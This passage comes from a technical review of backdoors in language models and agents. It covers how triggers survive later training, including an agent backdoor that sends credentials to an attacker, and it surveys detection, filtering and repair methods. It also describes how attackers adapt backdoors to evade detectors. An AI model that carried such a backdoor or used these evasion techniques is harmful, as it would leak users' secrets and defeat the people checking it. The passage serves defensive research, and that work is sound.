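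In these experiments, the second round included some of the clean film reviews from the first. Users often mix in old data like this, a practice called replay, to keep a model from losing earlier skills. Without replay, the Qwen model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 81% and the backdoor's success rate to 67%. With replay, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time. Freezing some of the weights had the same side effect of preserving the backdoor, which again worked every time. Accuracy on reviews was 95%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% without freezing.

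A user who replays a task's data to preserve the model's earlier skills may preserve the backdoor too. This is probably most likely when the backdoor is closely tied to that task. The plain backdoor in the Qwen model stayed at 0% despite the replay.

The Qwen results only partly support the claim by Cui and colleagues that their attack preserves clean accuracy. After both rounds, the backdoored model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for an untampered model trained the same way. A user with a reference score could notice the gap. When the order of the rounds was reversed, however, the backdoored model scored 58%.

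### Agents and reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues studied the training that developers now use for programming agents. The backdoor made an agent send a file of credentials to the attacker when it read a certain comment in the code. The developer first fine-tuned the model on clean records of solved tasks, then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and is trained towards the attempts that earn a higher reward. In this case, the agent earned rewards for fixing software faults.

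| Size of model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoor. The changes during reinforcement learning could be chance, since each figure comes from only 100 test cases. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the success rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, which could also be chance. A rise from 51% to 70% in the 7-billion-weight model is less likely to be chance, but it comes from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. Zhan and colleagues do not establish why such increases happen or whether they would recur.

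Reinforcement learning could change the model much less than fine-tuning could, because its learning rate was a hundredth as high and it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. As a rule of thumb, Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate at each step, so fine-tuning could move a weight by up to about 0.15 and reinforcement learning by less than 0.0001. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning inherently leaves backdoors intact, and a longer run at a higher rate might remove more. The training did have some effect on ordinary behaviour, as the 7-billion-weight agent went from solving 20 of 300 test tasks to solving 27.

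Zhan and colleagues also mention *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which backdoors that made a model write vulnerable code survived reinforcement learning meant to make it safe. In their own tests, they instead reward the model only for success at programming.

Even an 8% success rate can be dangerous in an agent, because the agent may meet the trigger many times. If each encounter had an independent 8% chance of success, ten encounters would give the attacker a 57% chance of getting the credentials at least once. A spammer can also keep retrying a trigger that works 8% of the time, but one stolen credential can do far more harm than one delivered spam message.

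Here too, backdoors built to persist survived better than plain ones. In the 7-billion-weight model, one of them still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In the largest model, the figures were 37% and 36%. As with Cui and colleagues' results, an average over plain backdoors underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve.

### When a trigger starts to do something else

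All these studies measure whether the trigger still produces the attacker's original behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, show that this measure can miss part of what happens. Their agent had 8 billion weights and could, for example, delete files or transfer money when it encountered a trigger such as a place name, a range of internet addresses or a request in French. They then trained a second backdoor into the same model and checked how this affected the first.

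Over 115 experiments, there were four outcomes:

- In about 56% the original backdoor was gone.
- In 19% the original trigger still worked but now set off the second backdoor's action, which the researchers call rerouting.
- In 10% the original backdoor survived in part.
- In 15% it persisted in full.

A test that checked only for the original action would count a rerouted backdoor as removed, although the model still reacts to the trigger. Rerouting occurred mostly when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. In those cases the original backdoor was always either erased or rerouted. Original backdoors were also harder to remove when a model had more than one. In models with two to four, the second round of training erased only 28 of 78, or 36%.

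The second backdoor was part of a defense in which the defender plants a known backdoor and later removes it, hoping to remove an unknown one as well. These percentages therefore don't apply to an ordinary user, who trains on clean data, but they do show that later training can change a trigger's effect without eliminating it.

Some backdoors stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model, so a test of the downloaded weights alone may find nothing.

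### Conditions that help or harm a backdoor

| Condition | Effect on the backdoor | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Usually weakens it, sometimes at a large cost in accuracy | BERT, XLNet | Kurita and colleagues |
| Smaller batches alone | Hardly any | BERT | Kurita and colleagues |
| More training examples | Weakens it from about 128,000, neutralises it at 512,000 | BERT | Shen and colleagues |
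| More passes over the same data | Weakens it a little, then levels off | BERT | Shen and colleagues |
| New data in a later round | Weakens it further | Agent, 7 billion weights | Zhan and colleagues |
| Trigger word common in the user's data | No clear effect | BERT | Shen and colleagues |
| Trigger word important to the task | Often weakens it | BERT | Shen and colleagues |
| Most weights frozen | Preserves it, less reliably with P-tuning v2 | BERT, RoBERTa, LLaMA | Zhao and colleagues |
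| Prompt tuning with a fixed-vector backdoor | Preserves it | RoBERTa | Wei and colleagues |
| Replay of earlier clean data | Preserves a backdoor built to persist | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Cui and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning at a very low rate | Little change | Agents, 3 to 30 billion weights | Zhan and colleagues |
| Training in a second backdoor | Erases it in 56% of cases, reroutes it in 19% | Agent, 8 billion weights | Huang and colleagues |

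## Detecting and removing backdoors

Fine-tuning on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but only as a side effect. A user who wants more protection can examine the model before deploying it, screen the texts it receives, or repair its weights. Most of these defences need something the user may not have, such as a clean copy of the model.

### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. Changing even one weight changes the string, so users can detect an altered download by comparing its checksum with the one the publisher lists. A digital signature also shows that the file came from the holder of a particular key.

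Checksums and signatures prove where a file came from, but not that it is harmless. An attacker can list a correct checksum for a tampered model and sign it with their own key. Kurita and colleagues recommend checksums but note that weights are only as trustworthy as their source, so independent auditors still need ways to find backdoors.

Checksums help detect false mirrors and silent changes. In the Hugging Face incident of November 2026, anyone who had recorded the checksums of the clean files could have noticed the malicious update.

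### Trying every word

Kurita and colleagues also propose a simple test of the finished classifier. The user inserts each word in the vocabulary into a set of sample texts, records how often the word changes the label to a given class, and plots this flip rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. A common word such as "great" may flip labels for good reasons, but a rare word with no obvious meaning shouldn't.

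On the sentiment and toxicity classifiers, the triggers were easy to distinguish from other rare words. They were harder to pick out on the spam filter, where the attack had worked less well. The test is fast enough for a small model. Trying 30,000 tokens in 100 texts each takes 3 million classifications, or 50 minutes at 1,000 per second. The test fails if the backdoor needs two tokens together, as in Li and colleagues' attack.

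AttenTD, a detector by Lyu and colleagues, combines a similar test with their finding that triggers draw the focus of attention heads. It inserts 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into clean reviews and keeps the words that flip at least 90% of the labels. It also builds phrases from the five words that most reduce the probability of the correct label. If any of these candidates draws the focus of some heads, AttenTD reports a backdoor.

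The detector classified BERT models as clean or backdoored with 94% to 97% accuracy on four review datasets. Four other detectors, three of them designed for images, reached between 45% and 73%. But the triggers and the search list appear to come from the same lexicon of neutral words, which makes the test much easier than a real search. A string such as "cf" is presumably not on the list. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method may be able to evade it.

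### Searching with gradients

Neural Cleanse, a method from image recognition, uses gradients to look for a trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign all other images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

Words can't change by small amounts, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the search to embeddings. They inserted an adjustable vector at random places in 100 clean texts and trained it for 1,000 steps to produce the target label. They ran 20 searches at once, then looked up the real words whose embeddings were nearest to each trained vector. The table shows how often a trigger word was among the ten nearest, for toxicity classifiers whose triggers were either bare words inserted at random or TrojanLM's full sentences.

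| Model | Trigger | Bare words | TrojanLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One noun | 75% | 25% |
| BERT | Noun and verb | 75% | 19% |
| BERT | Noun and adjective | 81% | 31% |
| XLNet | One noun | 88% | 38% |
| XLNet | Noun and verb | 13% | 6% |
| XLNet | Noun and adjective | 25% | 6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute TrojanLM's advantage to its more complicated triggers and the counterexamples it uses in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because single-noun triggers involve neither and show a similar gap. TrojanLM's models may have learned to respond to a word inside a complete sentence, while the search inserts a vector without a surrounding sentence.

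Even the 75% is higher than a defender would achieve, because the researchers knew the trigger and could recognise it among the neighbours. A real user might have to check up to 200 words, ten for each of the 20 vectors. When Lyu and colleagues tested whether Neural Cleanse could detect if a model had a backdoor at all, it did about as well as guessing.

### Searching for the attacker's vector

Trigger searches of this kind work poorly against task-agnostic backdoors, which have no target label. Wei and colleagues tested PICCOLO, a newer search method for text, on twelve pre-trained models that contained Shen and colleagues' fixed-vector backdoor. PICCOLO never found a real trigger in 20 attempts per model.

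LMSanitator searches for the attacker's output vector instead. It needs only the model and about 2,000 clean, unlabeled sentences. It inserts a few adjustable vectors into each sentence and trains them to push the model's output away from its normal value while making the outputs for different sentences alike. Ordinary words rarely have both effects. The search restarts many times from different points, and an extra loss term steers it away from output vectors it has already found.

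LMSanitator found at least one of the attacker's vectors in all 12 models. In a larger test, it classified 960 models as clean or backdoored with 92.8% accuracy. Its accuracy was 98% for the base version of BERT but only 85% for the large version of RoBERTa. It also recovered 11 of the 12 vectors in two backdoored models that NeuBA's developers had published on Hugging Face.

When backdoors are rare, most of the models LMSanitator flags would be clean, despite its accuracy of 92.8%. It wrongly flagged 29 of 480 clean models and missed 40 of 480 backdoored ones. At these rates, if 100 models out of 100,000 had a backdoor, it would flag about 6,100 models, and only 92 of those would be backdoored. A user can choose another model after a false alarm, but a repository that scanned every upload would need a second check.

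### Searching for the words

In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that fine-tuning changes the model's outputs, so a vector found beforehand may no longer match. The trigger words stay the same, so Patronus searches for words instead. It evaluates them by their effect on the output representation rather than on a label. The table shows the average cosine similarities the search relies on.

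| Texts compared | Clean BERT | Backdoored BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Two different clean texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two different texts with triggers | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Texts with and without a trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

Patronus starts with several random words and repeatedly replaces them. To choose a replacement for a word $t$, it uses the gradient of the search loss $L$ to estimate the effect of every word $w$ in the vocabulary:

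$$\arg\min_w\ (e_w - e_t) \cdot \nabla_{e_t} L$$

Here $e_w$ and $e_t$ are the words' embeddings. The loss is low when texts with the same candidate word have similar outputs, and these outputs differ from those of clean texts and of texts with other candidates. Patronus reports a candidate as a trigger if adding it lowers a text's similarity to its original below 0.4 and raises the similarity between different texts above 0.9.

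Zhao, Zhao and colleagues backdoored 436 models with NeuBA or one of two versions of Shen and colleagues' attack, and Patronus detected all but one. Finding every trigger in a model was harder. The most thorough search recovered 99% to 100% of short triggers but only 77% to 86% of longer words that the model splits into pieces. About half of the words it reported were real triggers, and the rest had a similar effect on the output, apparently as a by-product of planting several triggers in one model.

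None of the 15 clean models caused a false alarm. With so few models, though, even a false alarm rate of 18% would produce this result one time in 20.

Patronus searches for words, so it can't find a trigger that is a sentence structure, like SynGhost's. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues argue that style triggers are easy to spot because they change a text so much. Their example, text rewritten in the style of the Bible, is unusually conspicuous.

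### Reading a trigger from the weights

All these searches run the suspect model. A user who has a trusted copy of the original can compare the two models' weights instead. For BERT, one older method looks for tokens whose embeddings have changed more than is usual for tokens of their frequency. This should work well against Yang and colleagues' attack, which changes only the trigger's embedding, but it can't detect a backdoor that lies entirely in the transformer layers.

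*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) addresses backdoors in the layers. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. Let $x_k$ be token $k$'s vector when it reaches that matrix, which the user measures by running the reference model. The length of $\Delta W x_k$ shows how much the change in weights affects this token.

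The raw lengths are nearly useless, because every fine-tuning run tends to amplify the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The user therefore needs at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same original, plus one as the reference, to find out what is normal. If $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the average and standard deviation of a token's score across comparisons of clean models, the final score is

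$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

A token that scores 5.0, when 4.8 is normal and the standard deviation is 0.5, has a $z$ of only 0.4. A token that scores 2.0, when 1.0 is normal and the standard deviation is 0.1, has a $z$ of 10 and is much more suspicious.

Khilar computed this score at several places in the first nine layers and took each token's highest value. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in the small model SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2 with 355 million weights, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary.

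The score can also indicate whether a model has a backdoor. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a different learning rate from the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms.

The method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the backdoor itself. Restoring all the weights it had examined to their original values still left the backdoor with a success rate of 97%. The main experiments used one artificial question-answering task and models with at most half a billion weights. Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites a detector for backdoored LoRA adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

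### Filtering texts at run time

A filter can remove trigger words from the input before it reaches the model, even when the trigger is unknown. ONION, one such filter, removes each word in turn and uses a language model to measure the perplexity of the remaining text. If perplexity falls sharply without a word such as "cf", the text is more natural without it, and ONION deletes the word before passing the text to the classifier.

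ONION also deletes ordinary words, which hurts accuracy on short texts. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues tested it on a BERT model with one version of Shen and colleagues' backdoor. On SST-2, the attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 58.0%, but clean accuracy also fell from 91.9% to 78.9%. On the longer IMDb reviews, the success rate fell from 99.7% to 48.0%, and clean accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 90.8%. ONION should delete little from a fluent sentence like TrojanLM's.

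STRIP tests whether a prediction holds when the input is altered. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to text by randomly dropping about half of the incoming text's words and inserting the rest into a clean reference text. The classifier should be uncertain about the mixture if the input was ordinary, but still confident in the attacker's label if the mixture contains the trigger. STRIP measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is 0.69 for an even split between two labels and 0.06 for a split of 99% to 1%.

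The researchers set the threshold so that STRIP wrongly flagged 5% of clean texts. The table shows the share of triggered texts that STRIP caught. In each cell, the first figure is for non-toxic inputs and the second for toxic ones.

| Model | Trigger | Bare words | TrojanLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One noun | 90% / 66% | 44% / 6% |
| BERT | Noun and verb | 92% / 77% | 44% / 59% |
| BERT | Noun and adjective | 95% / 81% | 56% / 71% |
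| XLNet | One noun | 67% / 52% | 52% / 59% |
| XLNet | Noun and verb | 59% / 22% | 39% / 46% |
| XLNet | Noun and adjective | 47% / 21% | 67% / 48% |

TrojanLM was harder to detect than bare words in BERT, but not consistently in XLNet. STRIP caught more word pairs than single nouns in BERT, which is odd because if each word has a 50% chance of staying in the mixture, both words of a pair remain only a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pairs are easier to catch because they are more complicated, but that doesn't explain how both words would survive the mixing.

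The 5% false alarm rate is a problem in itself. An e-mail filter that handled 10,000 clean messages a day would flag 500 of them, and someone would have to decide what to do with each.

LMSanitator can filter more precisely if its earlier search found the attacker's vectors. For each incoming text, it counts how many entries of the model's output have the same sign as the corresponding entry of a known vector $V$:

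$$N = \sum_{n=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{sign}(h_n) = \text{sign}(V_n)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the output and $d$ is its number of entries. For clean texts, usually less than 70% of the signs match. If more than 80% match (at least 615 of 768 in BERT-base), LMSanitator treats the text as containing a trigger. It then removes words, first one at a time and then in longer runs, until the match disappears, and classifies the remaining text.

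Wei and colleagues compared LMSanitator with a simple version of ONION on a RoBERTa model trained for RTE. LMSanitator cut the success rate of Shen and colleagues' attack from 99.0% to 8.4% and left clean accuracy at 75.5%. ONION cut the success rate to 36.1% and clean accuracy to 73.9%. On five-class Yelp reviews with the larger RoBERTa, LMSanitator cut the success rate from 86.7% to 23.6%, and ONION cut it to 66.3%.

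Across 72 combinations of attack, model and task, LMSanitator brought the attack success rate below 5% in 50 cases. The researchers manually added any vectors that the search had missed in these tests, so the results measure the filter's performance after a perfect search. The filter also assumes that the user has frozen the pre-trained weights, as in prompt tuning, because full fine-tuning can move the outputs too far for the signs to match.

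### Repairing a BERT model

If the user knows the triggers, they can train the model to ignore them. Patronus offers two ways to do this with the words its search finds. The first inserts the triggers into copies of the user's labelled texts and trains the model on these copies with their correct labels. The second, which needs no labels, trains the model's output for a text with a trigger to match its output for the same text without it, while a frozen copy of the model keeps clean outputs from drifting.

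Zhao, Zhao and colleagues compared these repairs with others on the same backdoored BERT they used for ONION. Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean text, since these may serve the backdoor. Resetting replaces the upper layers' weights with random ones before fine-tuning. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

| Repair | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News | Lingspam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
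| None | 99.6 / 91.9 | 99.7 / 92.8 | 91.4 / 93.7 | 98.1 / 99.1 |
| Pruning | 59.9 / 91.2 | 24.6 / 92.8 | 72.6 / 93.3 | 5.8 / 99.3 |
| Resetting upper layers | 99.5 / 92.1 | 99.2 / 93.2 | 77.6 / 94.2 | 44.6 / 99.7 |
| Patronus with labels | 10.2 / 91.6 | 7.2 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 94.4 | 2.1 / 99.7 |
| Patronus without labels | 9.0 / 91.7 | 9.0 / 92.8 | 3.5 / 94.2 | 5.2 / 99.1 |
| Untampered BERT | 8.0 / 92.7 | 9.3 / 93.0 | 5.6 / 94.2 | 4.1 / 99.3 |

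Both Patronus repairs brought the attack success rate close to that of an untampered model. The worst result was on offensive tweets, where the repair without labels left the rate at 45.6%, compared with 30.9% for untampered BERT. Pruning's results varied so much between tasks that a user could not rely on it.

The repair with labels doesn't fully erase the backdoor. The classifier then labeled triggered texts correctly, but they still formed their own clusters in the model's output. After the repair without labels, triggered texts mixed with the clean ones. This is a reason to prefer the repair without labels if the user plans to adapt the same model to several tasks.

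The comparison favours Patronus because its developers ran the competing methods and the test used the kind of backdoor it was designed for. Its search would be much less useful against a backdoor that has no word trigger.

### Repairing attention heads

Other repairs target the attention heads. According to Jin and colleagues, a method called PURE prunes heads that focus abnormally on single tokens, but it works less well on sentence-length triggers. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, removing drifting heads left most of the backdoor in place.

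Jin and colleagues adjust suspicious heads instead of removing them. Their method doesn't require a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. When an input makes many heads unusually alike, it gives each head a safety score:

$$S = 1 - \left[\alpha\, c + (1-\alpha)\, g\right]$$

Here $c$ is the head's highest cosine similarity to any other head, $g$ measures how strongly the model's loss depends on the head, scaled so that the largest value is 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a head with $c = 0.98$ and $g = 0.9$ scores 0.06, while one with $c = 0.3$ and $g = 0.2$ scores 0.75. Training then pulls the attention patterns of low-scoring heads towards the average pattern of high-scoring heads. A final round of fine-tuning on a few clean examples restores accuracy, with a low learning rate for the low-scoring heads so that the backdoor doesn't return.

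Jin and colleagues report that this repair greatly reduces attack success while preserving performance. One weakness is that the score counts a head as safe partly because the model hardly depends on it, so the repair can make important heads behave like unimportant ones. Many heads in ordinary models are also alike because they all attend to the first token. The dependence term helps exclude these heads if they contribute little, but it can't identify a backdoor by itself.

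### Mixing in clean weights and planting known backdoors

Fine-Mixing combines the suspect weights with those of a clean copy of the same model and then fine-tunes the result. This dilutes a backdoor without searching for its trigger, but the user needs the clean copy.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin and colleagues propose a method that needs only clean training data. The defender plants two backdoors with known triggers that make the model give the same harmless answer. Extra training draws the model's final vectors for the two triggers together. In their tests, texts with the attacker's unknown trigger ended up with vectors near these and tended to produce the planted answer too. The defender then trains the model to respond correctly to the known triggers, which should also correct its response to the unknown one.

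The researchers compared both methods with plain fine-tuning on SST-2, using models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The table gives the attack success rate and clean accuracy, averaged over three triggers.

| Repair | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 / 93.5 | 95.0 / 95.1 | 99.3 / 94.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.5 / 93.8 | 90.3 / 95.7 | 89.6 / 94.7 |
| Mixing in clean weights | 18.7 / 94.6 | 27.5 / 94.0 | 9.4 / 94.3 |
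| Planting known backdoors | 5.9 / 94.6 | 2.9 / 95.4 | 4.4 / 94.4 |

Planting known backdoors gave the lowest average attack success rate in every model. Mixing worked well on most triggers, but one trigger phrase in Mistral still had a success rate of 49.2%.

The method works only if the unknown backdoor is removed along with the planted ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with agents, planting a second backdoor did not always remove the original, so results on SST-2 may not hold for agents. Planting a backdoor is also risky, because the final training may fail to remove it and leave the model with an additional backdoor.

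### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used attacks published before the defence was designed, and the developers often knew what kind of backdoor to expect. Wei and colleagues, for example, adjusted LMSanitator's settings on backdoored models they had built with one of the attacks they later tested it against. An ordinary user has no such models, and a real attacker can read the paper and change the attack.

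Wei and colleagues tested this attack by training a backdoored RoBERTa model to give less uniform outputs for triggered texts. LMSanitator's detection rate fell from 100% to 3%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 100% to 41%, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. A spammer might still find those rates acceptable. Using fewer triggers helped the attacker less, and LMSanitator still detected at least 77% of these models.

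Patronus held up better when Zhao, Zhao and colleagues tried to weaken each of the three signals that its search uses. Most of these changes ruined the attack. The one that didn't made the outputs for different triggers more alike, but Patronus still found about 92% of those triggers, and its repairs brought the attack's success rate back to normal on four tasks. The defence's developers designed all of these attacks and may not have thought of the best way around it.

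Khilar found two ways to defeat the method of reading triggers from weights. The first, keeping the backdoor out of the examined layers and disguising the gap, reduced the method's success to 0 of 16 models. The second, training the backdoor to keep the detection score low, defeated the method in all eight models tested, while the attack still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. In these eight models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places examined, but not in the combined score. A longer list of candidates might therefore have included it, at the risk of more false alarms on clean models.

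Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that an attacker can give certain kinds of networks a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights can detect. These proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors that come from ordinary training on poisoned text.

### An example: a small firm with 5,000 labelled examples

Suppose a small firm wants to sort customer messages as urgent or routine. It has 5,000 labelled messages and a specialised encoder downloaded from an unknown uploader. It has no clean copy of the encoder, so it can't use Fine-Mixing or Khilar's method.

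The firm should first record the file's checksum so that it can detect later changes. It can then run Patronus before any fine-tuning, since the search needs only unlabeled general text. In Zhao, Zhao and colleagues' tests, the most thorough search took about an hour per model. If the search finds a trigger, the sensible response is to discard the encoder. Repair makes sense only if there is no good substitute.

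If the search finds nothing, the firm can train on 4,000 messages and keep 1,000 for testing. Updating all the weights is safer than using LoRA, but three passes over 4,000 messages are only 375 steps. Shen and colleagues' backdoors survived training on twice as many examples, so the firm should not count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

The next step is to add each token in the vocabulary to test messages and run the finished classifier on them, which may reveal a trigger built for this task. With 100 messages from each of two classes and 30,000 tokens, this takes 6 million classifications, or 100 minutes at 1,000 per second. If the classifier is 93% accurate, a harmless token will leave about 7 of 100 messages misclassified. A rare token that leaves 60 misclassified is worth investigating.

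A run-time filter is harder to justify. The firm could try ONION on its test messages and drop it if accuracy falls as much as it did on SST-2. STRIP would wrongly flag about 100 of 2,000 clean messages a day. That might be acceptable if an employee can read the flagged messages quickly.

These checks would probably miss a trigger that is a fluent sentence or a sentence structure. If one misclassified message could do serious harm, the firm would be better off with a general encoder from a publisher it trusts, even if that encoder is slightly less accurate.
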